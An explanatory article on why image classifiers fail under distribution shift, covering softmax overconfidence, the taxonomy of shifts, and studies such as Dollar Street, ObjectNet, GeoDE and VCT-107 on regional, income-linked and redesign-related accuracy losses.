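# Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar product designs, and how background cues mislead them

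## What does an image classifier learn, and what counts as a distribution shift?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns photographs to categories. It learns to do this from photographs that people have labelled. If nearly all the soap in those photographs came in pump bottles, the classifier may label a bar of soap "cheese".

Commercial products make mistakes of this kind. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal that six recognition systems all labelled as food. An object may look different from the examples in the training data, or it may look the same but appear in unusual surroundings. Both are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on.

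### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable constants, turns that grid into a shorter list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar images have embeddings that are close together. A final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Because the embedding summarises the whole photograph, the final layer does not separate soap in the foreground from the sink behind it.

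Scores can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the classifier applies a function called softmax, which raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{o_i}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score for class $j$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier has just three classes and a bar of soap produces these invented scores:

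| Class | Score | $e$ to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.926 |
| soap dispenser | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.046 |
| water bottle | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.028 |

The model labels the bar of soap "cheese", with a probability of 93%. The probabilities always add up to one and there is no "none of these" option, so the model has to assign the soap to one of the listed classes. Such a model is called a *closed-set classifier*. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces the problem to a "closed world assumption" built into softmax, that every input belongs to one of the $K$ classes, however little it resembles the training data.

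The 93% also means less than it seems to, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Subtracting 6 from every score makes the evidence for all three classes weak, but the probabilities stay the same. Doubling every score doubles the gaps and raises "cheese" to 99.7%. If the scores nearly tie, at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the top class gets only 37%, but the program still outputs it unless someone has added a rule to reject low-confidence answers.

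Such a rule is unreliable because unfamiliar objects don't always produce low confidence, meaning a low probability for the top class. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds, and then ran it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80 on the house numbers, against 0.95 on CIFAR-10's own test images. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

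The problem is worse when unfamiliar images resemble the training images. In the same experiments, a network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.49 on greyscale photographs of objects, but 0.82 on a related collection of handwritten characters. Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise images. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a sister collection of everyday photographs with other classes. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) reports a similar pattern on larger photographs, where plain softmax gave unknown objects relatively high probabilities, especially when they were close in meaning to known classes. This is a problem for packaged goods, since a new shampoo looks a lot like the old ones.

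A theorem partly explains this, although it covers less than the experiments do. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the network's confidence towards 100%. This happens because, far from the training data, the class scores grow in proportion to the input, so the gaps between them grow too. Pixel values have a maximum, however, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs.

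### What training optimises, and what a test score measures

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's constants to reduce its average loss on $n$ labelled photographs:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The $x_i$ are the photographs, the $y_i$ are their labels, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ measures how bad each answer is. The usual choice for $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If "soap dispenser" is the correct label in the table above, the loss is about 3.1. If the model had assigned that label the probability of 0.926, the loss would have been 0.08.

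Researchers use the average loss on a sample in place of the expected loss over the whole population it came from, because nobody can compute the latter. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls the sample average the empirical risk and the population figure the risk. A test set works the same way. Researchers hold back some labelled photographs from the same source and count the errors on them to estimate the error rate for that source.

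Test accuracy on images from one source can be a poor guide to accuracy on images from another. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one soap photograph in a thousand in the test set shows a bar, and that the classifier gets every bar wrong and everything else right. Its test accuracy on soap is 99.9%, but in a town where half the soap comes in bars, it would score 50%. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup of images where the model does worst, would be zero in both cases and reveal the fault, but only if someone had thought to treat bars as a subgroup.

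Two other common measures are *top-1 accuracy*, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, and *top-5 accuracy*, the share for which the correct class is among the five highest. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient, sometimes too much so. If a checkout camera ranks the right product fourth, the image counts as correct even though the customer is charged for the wrong product.

A classifier's accuracy can drop a lot even on new images carefully collected from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedure closely, using the same photo-sharing site and the same kind of paid labellers with the same instructions. They also chose images from a similar upload period, because classes such as cell phones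 had changed a good deal since then. Top-1 accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model's fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. With 10,000 new images, chance explains about one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. But the ranking of the models barely changed. Test scores therefore seem fairly useful for comparing models, at least under a shift this mild, but poor predictors of the accuracy a user will get.

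### Three ways for a distribution to change

No method is guaranteed to work on new images without some assumption about how they relate to the training images. Dive into Deep Learning gives a contrived example in which the images stay the same but every "cat" is now labeled "dog". No classifier could detect this change from the images alone. Theorists therefore group shifts by what stays fixed. Here $p$ is the distribution in training, $q$ is the distribution in use, $x$ is an image, and $y$ is its label.

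In *covariate shift*, the distribution of images changes, but the correct label for any given image does not, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. An example is bars of soap replacing pump bottles when both are labeled "soap".

In *label shift*, the class frequencies change but the distribution of images within each class stays the same, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, a shop stocks far more sun cream in July than in January, but the tubes look the same.

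In *concept shift*, the rule that connects images to labels changes, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. DeVries and colleagues found an example in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world. Its labels sometimes describe what an item is used for, so "refrigerators" in poorer households may be pots and pans that people use to keep things cool. A labeller elsewhere would label the same picture as a pot.

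Label shift and covariate shift can overlap. More sun cream in July also changes the overall mix of images, so if every picture has exactly one right label, the July shelf meets the definition of covariate shift too. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between the two "subtle", but it affects how an engineer corrects for the shift. Correcting for label shift requires only the new class frequencies. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training image by $q(x)/p(x)$, so that images typical of the new conditions count for more. This works only if every image that can occur in use also had some chance of occurring in training. A package launched last week had no chance of appearing in last year's photographs, so $p(x)$ is zero for images of it, and reweighting the old images cannot make up for the missing ones.

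### Appearance, context and the class list

Covariate shift is too broad a category to be useful for products, because it combines two kinds of distribution shift. In an *appearance shift*, the object itself looks different, for example after a redesign, while in a *context shift*, the object looks the same but its surroundings differ. DeVries and colleagues looked through examples and described both. Dish soap looks different from place to place, and toothbrushes turn up in homes without a bathroom. But a photograph from another home usually changes both the object and the room, so an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other constant to tell how much each contributes.

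Some changes fit neither term well. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical images of each class and marked the differences. Style and type, two of the listed factors, clearly belong to appearance. Pose and occlusion (something hides part of the object) are harder to place, because only the camera's view has changed.

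What counts as context also depends on which label is being predicted. A *context cue* is anything in the image outside the object that helps predict its label, such as the background or a neighbouring object. Any kind of cue that stops predicting the label when conditions change is a *shortcut*. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides an image into content that determines the label and content that does not. This division is complicated by beach and snow, which are backgrounds in some datasets but labels in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Similarly, a washbasin is a context cue for soap but also an ImageNet class.

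People easily confuse three situations here. Take a shop whose classifier has a class for a certain shampoo.

- The maker puts the old shampoo in a new bottle. This is appearance shift. The right label is still on the list, so a correct answer remains possible.
- A customer photographs the old bottle on a car seat instead of a shelf. This is context shift. The right label is on the list and the bottle itself offers all the evidence it ever did.
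- The maker launches a conditioner. No label fits, every possible answer is wrong, and the only useful output would be a refusal.

Researchers call the conditioner case *semantic shift*, and the task of rejecting such inputs open-set recognition. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, so both can occur at once, as when a new product appears in an unfamiliar setting. Terminology varies between sources. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, whereas in the textbook it means a change in the labelling rule.

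Whether a redesigned bottle counts as a new product depends on how specific the classifier's classes are. If a single class covers all shampoo, the bottle still belongs to that class and only its appearance has changed. But shops often work with *SKUs*, or stock-keeping units, each of which is one specific product down to flavour and size. A redesign that also shrinks the bottle may then create a new SKU, for which the classifier has no label.

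The bar of soap is also a borderline case. To test ImageNet classifiers on Dollar Street, researchers must match the two lists of categories. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs "soap for hands and body" with "soap dispenser", and "toys" with "toyshop". Under that mapping, a classifier shown a bar of soap is marked correct only if it labels it a soap dispenser, so part of the measured error on such photographs may come from the mapping rather than the classifier.

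### Models that start from a larger network

Most engineers start with a *pretrained* network, one already trained on a large general collection of images, and reuse its embeddings. The simplest way to do this is with a *linear probe*, which keeps the network frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings to recognize the new classes. A shop can then add a redesigned bottle by collecting some photographs of it and refitting the classifier.

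In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed list of classes with text. Their model, CLIP, has one network that embeds images and another that embeds text, and it learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. For each batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, training pushes the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs together and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairings apart. Models trained this way are *CLIP-type models*.

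To classify a photograph, the user supplies candidate descriptions, such as "a photo of a soap dispenser". The model embeds them, measures how closely each one matches the embedding of the image, and passes the scaled similarities through softmax. This is called *zero-shot classification* because it needs no labelled examples for the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training photographs. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

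CLIP still uses a softmax over the candidate names it is given. A user can add "a bar of soap" with one line of text, but if they leave it out, the probabilities still add up to one over the wrong names. The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, because Radford and colleagues use it for datasets that CLIP did not train on, even if its training data included the same kinds of objects. Its 400 million training pictures from the web almost certainly include bars of soap, but they cannot include a package designed after the collection ended. Labelled photographs are also still useful. On average, zero-shot CLIP did about as well as a linear probe trained on the same embeddings with four examples per class, and on most datasets a probe trained on the full training set beat it by 10 to 25 points.

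A *vision-language model* is a language model that also takes images and answers questions about them in text. It needs no class list, although a prompt can impose one. The older definitions also apply to these models. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for them, describes covariate shift as a familiar label paired with an image that differs greatly from the training images. An existing shampoo in a redesigned bottle fits this description.

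## How much accuracy is lost when everyday objects look different?

People everywhere wash, cook and sit down, but the household objects they use look different from one home to the next. Several research groups have photographed these objects around the world and counted how often classifiers get them wrong, which provides a way to measure how changes in appearance affect accuracy.

### The income gap on Dollar Street

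Photographers for Dollar Street visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item" from the collection, which left 117 of the 135 classes. They then tested six systems. Five were the commercial services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM offered in February 2019. The sixth was a research network trained only on public images, including a large collection from the Chinese company Tencent.

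Each service uses its own set of labels, so a human annotator looked at each photograph and judged whether any of the service's five highest-ranked labels matched the Dollar Street label. The resulting score is a top-5 accuracy that depends partly on the annotator's judgment.

All six systems were less accurate on photographs from the poorest homes than on those from the richest. On average, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below 50 dollars a month than for homes with incomes above 3,500 dollars. Average accuracy by country ranged from roughly 60% to 90%, and Amazon's service was about 15 points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

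DeVries and colleagues illustrated the gap with two pairs of photographs, and the answers are worth reading in full.

| System | Soap, Nepal (288 dollars a month) | Soap, UK (1,890 dollars) | Spices, Philippines (262 dollars) | Spices, US (4,559 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich | toilet, design, art, sink | bottle, beer, counter, drink, open | bottle, wall, counter, food |
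| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking, delicious, healthy | people, faucet, healthcare, lavatory, wash closet | container, food, bottle, drink, stock | container, food, can, medicine, stock |
| Google | food, dish, cuisine, comfort food, spam | product, liquid, water, fluid, bathroom accessory | product, yellow, drink, bottle, plastic bottle | seasoning, seasoned salt, ingredient, spice, spice rack |
| Amazon | food, confectionary, sweets, burger | sink, indoors, bottle, sink faucet | beverage, beer, alcohol, drink, bottle | shelf, tin, pantry, furniture, aluminium |
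| IBM | food, food product, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, storage tank, toiletry, dispenser, soap dispenser | food, larder food supply, pantry, condiment, food seasoning | tin, food, pantry, paint, can |
| Research network | food, dish, matter, fast food, nutriment | lotion, toiletry, soap dispenser, dispenser, after shave | condiment, sauce, flavorer, catsup, hot sauce | spice rack, chili sauce, condiment, canned food, rack |

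None of the six systems recognized the Nepalese soap. Only IBM's service and the research network labeled the British soap "soap dispenser", while Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon mostly named the plumbing around it. A lenient annotator might accept Google's answer, "bathroom accessory", but a strict one would fail four of the six systems on the British soap.

The results for the spices are even more mixed. Microsoft's and Amazon's services labelled the Philippine spices as beer, while Google's service and the research network labelled the American photograph as a spice rack. IBM's service, however, did better on the Philippine photograph ("condiment") than on the American one ("paint"). The 10-point gap comes from thousands of photographs, about 2,370 in each income group, and these four only illustrate the errors behind it.

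All the annotators lived in the United States, which could have made them stricter about unfamiliar objects, but DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and judged this effect to be very small. They attributed the gap mainly to the training data. ImageNet and two other standard collections contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. The collections' makers also used English search terms, and searching for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi returns visibly different images. The researchers' supplementary results suggest that income also matters, independently of geography.

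### Which differences go with mistakes?

Looking through examples can suggest causes but can't rank them. Gustafson and colleagues tried to rank them in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. For each class they chose three prototypes, normally the photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, had classified correctly with the highest confidence. Ten annotators compared the remaining photographs in the class with these three and ticked which of sixteen factors, such as colour, shape, texture or background, set each one apart. They ticked 3.2 factors per photograph on average.

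This is slightly circular. The prototypes are images that are easy for a network to classify, so a photograph that differs from them is likely to be hard for similar networks.

The main model in the study was CLIP, which had to choose among the names of the Dollar Street classes. Its top-5 accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. This figure is not comparable with the 10-point drop from 2019, because Gustafson and colleagues divided the homes into three income groups instead of many narrow ones. They also counted an answer as correct only if it was on the photograph's list of labels, whereas human judges can accept a near miss. Most of the other networks they tested had drops of similar size, despite quite different designs.

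To connect the ticks with the mistakes, Gustafson and colleagues computed an error ratio for each factor $X$:

$$\text{error ratio}(X) = \frac{P(X \mid \text{error}) - P(X)}{P(X)}$$

Suppose annotators tick "texture" on 100 of 1,000 photographs. A model misclassifies 200 of the 1,000, including 54 ticked for texture. Texture appears on 10% of all photographs but 27% of the mistakes, so its error ratio is $(0.27 - 0.10)/0.10 = 1.7$. A ratio of zero would mean that texture is as common among the mistakes as among all photographs. A ratio of 1.7 means that it is 2.7 times as common, although the paper describes such a factor as "1.7x more likely".

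For CLIP in low-income homes, the ratio for texture was 1.7, followed by 1.2 for occlusion and 0.9 for dark lighting. In high-income homes, texture was not among the top five factors, and the highest ratio was 2.8, for objects that looked small in the picture. Texture also varied more with income than the other factors did. Annotators ticked it on 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones.

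Background had a lower error ratio than texture, occlusion and dark lighting. This is weaker evidence than it seems that background matters less, because the maximum possible ratio is lower for more common factors. A factor present in half of all photographs cannot have an error ratio above 1, even if it is present in every mistake, whereas a factor present in 10% of photographs can reach 9. Background was one of the three factors that annotators selected most often, along with pose and pattern, so its maximum possible ratio was lower than that of rarer factors.

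In Africa, background had the highest ratio of any factor for bathrooms (1.1) and showers (1.2), although it is hard to say what counts as the background of a bathroom. For African sofas, by contrast, texture had a ratio of 7.2, and for shaving equipment, shape had a ratio of 5.8.

These ratios are associations. A poor home may have rougher materials, dimmer rooms and more crowded shelves all at once, and the ratios don't show how much each one affects accuracy. Gustafson and colleagues checked two other explanations and found that accuracy had almost no correlation with image resolution and only a weak one with the number of training images per class.

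Even if texture actually caused mistakes, it could account for only part of the problem. Texture is ticked for 10.2% of low-income photographs and has a ratio of 1.7, so it appears on about 28% of CLIP's low-income mistakes. If CLIP handled the photographs ticked for texture as well as the rest, about a fifth of the mistakes would disappear.

Gustafson and colleagues went beyond correlation with a small experiment. Networks like ResNet-50 commonly rely on texture, and the experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one whose training discouraged this. On photographs marked for texture, top-5 accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% for low-income photographs, from 18.6% to 21.6% for African ones, and from 24.4% to 25.0% for Asian ones. Accuracy over all photographs rose from 32.2% to 33.0%.

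The gains occurred where they would be expected if texture caused some of the errors, which supports that explanation. They are also small, as the improved network still misclassified seven in ten of the texture photographs from low-income homes. The comparison gives no separate figure for high-income homes, so it does not show whether the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed.

### When the label is the problem

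Some of the measured gap may come from how the images are labelled rather than from errors in vision. A model that calls one of Dollar Street's "refrigerators" a pot may have recognised the object correctly and still be marked wrong.

Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the labels on 2,476 photographs, or 18.1% of those they examined. The researchers showed these photographs to a second group of people from several continents to see whether the labels made sense to someone from the same region. People from the same region were no more likely to accept the labels. They rejected 49.1%, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere.

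The researchers concluded that regional differences in what words mean are not an important source of variation. That seems fair, but if about half the labels on a fifth of the photographs look wrong even to people from the region, then roughly 9% of the labels are doubtful for everybody. The rejection rate was highest for toilet paper (88%), followed by refrigerators (84%), toothbrushes (79%) and sofas (78%). Toilet paper and sofas are also among the classes where CLIP's mistakes were strongly associated with texture. Some of the photographs labeled "sofa" may have an unusual texture because they actually show benches, in which case the texture finding is partly a result of wrong labels.

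*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping objects by what people do with them. A bed, a Nepali charpai and a Malawian straw mat are all used for sleeping. A Dollar Street photograph labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which a family in Malawi uses to clean their teeth. The researchers re-annotated the whole collection, naming the object shown in each photograph and describing its function. The resulting atlas covers 46 functions and 288 objects, and cites published sources, mostly ethnographic, for the pairings.

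On average, 38.25% of the photographs under a Dollar Street label showed an object with a different name. This is about twice the 18.1% that human annotators had disputed, but the method was less reliable. Language models extracted object names from machine-written captions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then flagged the names that conflicted with the labels. The researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand. A straw mat labelled "bed" would count as a conflict, although a person might accept the label.

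To test whether this affects accuracy, Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP as a search engine. If Dollar Street has $N$ photographs of stoves, they took the $N$ photographs whose embeddings best matched the word "stove". The *recall* is the share of these that were labelled as stoves. They then repeated the search with a description of the object's function, along the lines of "an object that provides heat for cooking".

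The function descriptions narrowed the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points per label. With SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type model, the reduction was 11 points. But overall recall also fell. For example, a search for an object that cleans dishes and utensils returned the utensils. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from worse results for richer homes rather than better results for poorer ones.

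Combining an object's name with its function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. Recall rose markedly for the poorer homes and fell slightly for the richer ones. The model and the photographs stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the wording. Some of the income gap is therefore due to the names used for objects. But this doesn't explain the result for the Nepalese soap, because "soap" is clearly the right name for it.

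### Photographs taken to order

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with labels by starting with an object's name and asking someone to photograph that object. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) did this for *ObjectNet* with 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose an object they had at home from a short list. A phone app then randomly assigned the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the object's rotation and the camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), so a hammer was as likely to be photographed in a bedroom as in a kitchen.

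The app showed no example pictures, because workers might have looked for an object that resembled the example. It displayed a box with labelled faces on the camera screen, and the worker lined up the object with the box. Nearly half of the 95,824 photographs failed the checks, many because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen. The final collection has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

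Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 on the shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, one of the six, got only 29% right on its first answer. Seven human annotators asked to name the objects in the scenes were correct around 95% of the time. The newer networks did better than the older ones on both collections, but the gap between the two scores hardly changed.

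To compare the effects of room and angle, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms from best to worst for each class, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The corresponding differences were 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

Those numbers probably overstate the effects, because ranking the rooms after seeing the results creates a difference even if none exists. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a network gets 29% of them right regardless of the room, chance alone will put the best of four rooms nearly 15 points above the worst on average. The true figure for chance is somewhat lower, because the network gets some classes almost always right or almost always wrong, and its accuracy on those varies less between rooms. Still, the 15-point difference for background is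 not much more than chance could produce. A fairer test would be to choose the typical room for each object in advance, such as the washroom for a plunger, and compare accuracy there with accuracy in the other rooms.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, ran the networks on the object alone instead of the entire scene. Accuracy improved by around 20–30%, but this made up for only about 10–15% of the loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported. The surroundings therefore explained some of the drop, but most of it had to do with the object itself, its angle or the quality of the picture. Borji also found that people have trouble recognising many ObjectNet photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the human score of 95%.

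A few extra training photographs helped less than usual. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per class, its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 per class, it reached 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight photographs per class typically add about 37 points. The gain may be smaller on ObjectNet because the angle and room change from one photograph to the next.

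The best models no longer show a gap of 40 points. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a family of CLIP-type models trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and 22 million captioned videos. The largest reached a zero-shot accuracy of 88.2% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, just ahead of SigLIP 2 at 88.0%. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet, but that score covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the comparison doesn't show that ObjectNet has become the easier of the two. *IronViT* (2026) still ranks the same two model families highest for average zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and four altered versions of it, although its tests did not include ObjectNet.

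Smaller models lose more accuracy when objects look different. The smallest Perception Encoder, which has about a twentieth of the largest one's image-processing parameters, scored 71.9% on ObjectNet. It trails the largest model by 7 points on ImageNet and by 16 on ObjectNet. A model small enough for a phone or a shop camera is therefore unlikely to match the largest model's 88% on ObjectNet.

### The same objects in six regions

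ObjectNet varied the angle and the room, but it was not designed to compare rich homes with poor ones or one region with another. To compare regions, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object in Africa, the Americas, East Asia, South-East Asia, West Asia and Europe. Their dataset, *GeoDE*, has 61,940 photographs, spread almost evenly over the regions and kinds of object.

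The instructions asked for one well-lit, unobstructed object per picture, filling at least a quarter of the frame. This removes occlusion, dark lighting and small size, three of the factors associated with CLIP's mistakes on Dollar Street. If those factors explained the whole difference between regions, it should have disappeared, but CLIP still scored 85.8% on the European photographs and 78.7% on the African ones. A linear probe, a simpler classifier that learned its classes from ImageNet photographs, scored 69.9% and 62.7%.

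The difference in accuracy between regions averages about 7 points, but it is much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. It recognised over 88% of fences in Europe, but only about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia. To check whether chance could explain such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues repeatedly divided the photographs into six random groups and measured how much accuracy varied between them. Even under a strict threshold that allowed for the number of comparisons, accuracy for 21 of the 40 objects varied more between regions than chance would predict.

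Object names caused some difficulty in GeoDE too. Workers sent in too few pictures of stoves until the researchers explained that the word covered any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. But the workers chose objects to fit the names, and a separate team checked every picture, so doubtful labels are less likely to explain the lost accuracy than they were for Dollar Street. The remaining explanations are the object's appearance and its surroundings, which GeoDE does not separate.

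Ramaswamy and colleagues then trained two linear probes, one on 38,353 ImageNet photographs and the other on 29,820 of the GeoDE photographs plus 8,533 from ImageNet. Both probes used the same frozen embeddings. The training sets were the same size so that any gain would come from the kind of image, not the number.

On GeoDE photographs that neither probe had trained on, average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. But much of this gain may come from how the pictures were taken. GeoDE photographs have a recognisable style, and a simple classifier could tell them from Dollar Street photographs 96% of the time. Training on photographs in that style helps on a test that uses the same style.

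Dollar Street is the fairer test because neither probe was trained on it. Training partly on GeoDE raised average accuracy on thirteen shared classes from 60% to 69%. That is less than half the gain on GeoDE's own pictures, but still a good result given that only the training images changed. At $1.08 per photograph, the GeoDE part of the training set cost about $32,000, not counting the researchers' time.

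The benefit was uneven. Accuracy rose from 49% to 65% for hand soap, from 19% to 36% for cleaning equipment, and from 36% to 63% for light fixtures, but it fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. To keep the total constant, the researchers had discarded more than three quarters of the ImageNet photographs, and for a few classes the discarded photographs may have been the more useful ones.

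## What happens when a product is redesigned?

Household objects differ from place to place, and their designs change over time. A classifier that learned phones, cars or shampoo bottles from old photographs may fail to recognize current designs. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, by Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues, measures this loss by training classifiers on photographs from one period and testing them on photographs from others.

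### Fourteen years of Flickr photographs

Their dataset, VCT-107, contains 951,176 photographs in 107 classes, all uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2007 and 2020. The researchers asked a language model for popular kinds of plants, animals, food, buildings, vehicles, household objects, electronic devices, sporting equipment and clothing, then searched Flickr for each name, year by year. To save labour, annotators labelled clusters of similar pictures instead of single ones. For the test photographs, all three annotators had to agree on each picture.

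The photographs fall into five two-year periods, from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020, with one-year gaps between them. In the main comparison, the researchers fitted a linear probe on 200 photographs per class from a single period, then tested it on 80 photographs per class from each of the five periods. They repeated this with networks pretrained on different data.

| Pretraining | Largest loss of accuracy between periods |
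|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 9.0% |
| DINOv2, 142 million images without labels | 7.2% |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 6.7% |
| CLIP, image-text pairs | 5.5% |

Each figure is the largest loss among twenty combinations of training and test periods, so the typical loss is smaller. DINOv2's average loss was 3.8%. Losses generally grew with the number of years between the two periods, whether the test photographs were older or newer than the training photographs.

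A 7% loss in accuracy matters more when accuracy starts high. A classifier that gets 95 of 100 photographs right would go from 5 errors to about 12.

The half-point difference between DINOv2 and ImageNet-21k is too small to mean much. The difference between the two ImageNet rows is more informative, because both networks have the same design and learned from labels. Pégeot and colleagues conclude that ordinary ImageNet pretraining is weak because it uses too little data, not because it uses labels. CLIP had the smallest loss, but they recommend self-supervised networks such as DINOv2, which were more accurate overall.

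The probe was trained only on old designs, but the network underneath it may have been trained on the new ones too. CLIP was released in 2021 and trained on pictures from the web, which may already have included cars and laptops from 2019 and 2020. The same goes for DINOv2, which was released later. A stricter test would use a network whose pretraining ended before the new designs came out.

Adding more photographs of the old designs improves accuracy less on designs from other years than on the old ones. When Pégeot and colleagues cut the training set from 200 photographs per class to 20, DINOv2's accuracy fell by 5.2% on the training period and by 3.3% on the others, a little under two-thirds as much.

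### How much of the loss is due to design?

Other things besides design changed between 2007 and 2020. People bought better cameras, and the mix of Flickr users and the way they framed their pictures changed too. Pégeot and colleagues acknowledge these changes, which mean that the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of design alone.

Animals are a rough control because they are not redesigned. Classifier performance fell more for human-made objects than for animals and plants. This suggests that design matters, because cameras and users alone should affect both groups about equally.

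The control has a flaw, however. Household objects and clothing were the hardest topics even when the training and test photographs came from the same period, while animals and plants were the easiest. A classifier that can barely tell a bowl from a cup may confuse them after a small change in lighting. The same change in cameras could therefore cause more errors on bowls than on lions, even if the bowls themselves had not changed.

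Other features of the dataset probably make the effect of design look smaller than it is. The researchers kept a class only if it had enough photographs in every year, which excludes objects that appeared or disappeared during the period. Flickr users also upload photographs of old designs, such as vintage cars, in every period. The comparison of topics leaves out electronic devices because only two such classes remained after the selection, although the laptop is one of the paper's examples of a visible redesign.

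In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared how much accuracy different kinds of network lose on images from after their training period. The task was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, so the "design" that changed was hairstyles and clothing. Larger convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, were about 93% accurate on portraits from the training period and lost up to 13.9 percentage points on later years. Frozen pretrained networks with a linear classifier on top lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

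The steadiest model was a small network with no built-in structure for handling image layout. Its accuracy fell 7.1 points, but it started at 69%, and on data from later years it was still about 17 points less accurate than the large convolutional networks. An operator who chose a model for its small drop would have picked the least accurate one. For the same reason, CLIP's 5.5% drop doesn't by itself show that CLIP is accurate.

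### Keeping up with new designs

A classifier trained on old laptops can learn new designs from new photographs, but training only on those photographs may reduce its accuracy on the old designs, which people still own. *Continual learning* methods update a model step by step while preserving what it learned before. Pégeot and colleagues applied several of these methods to the five periods in order. The network that computes the embeddings stayed largely fixed, and most of the methods stored a statistical summary of each class instead of its photographs.

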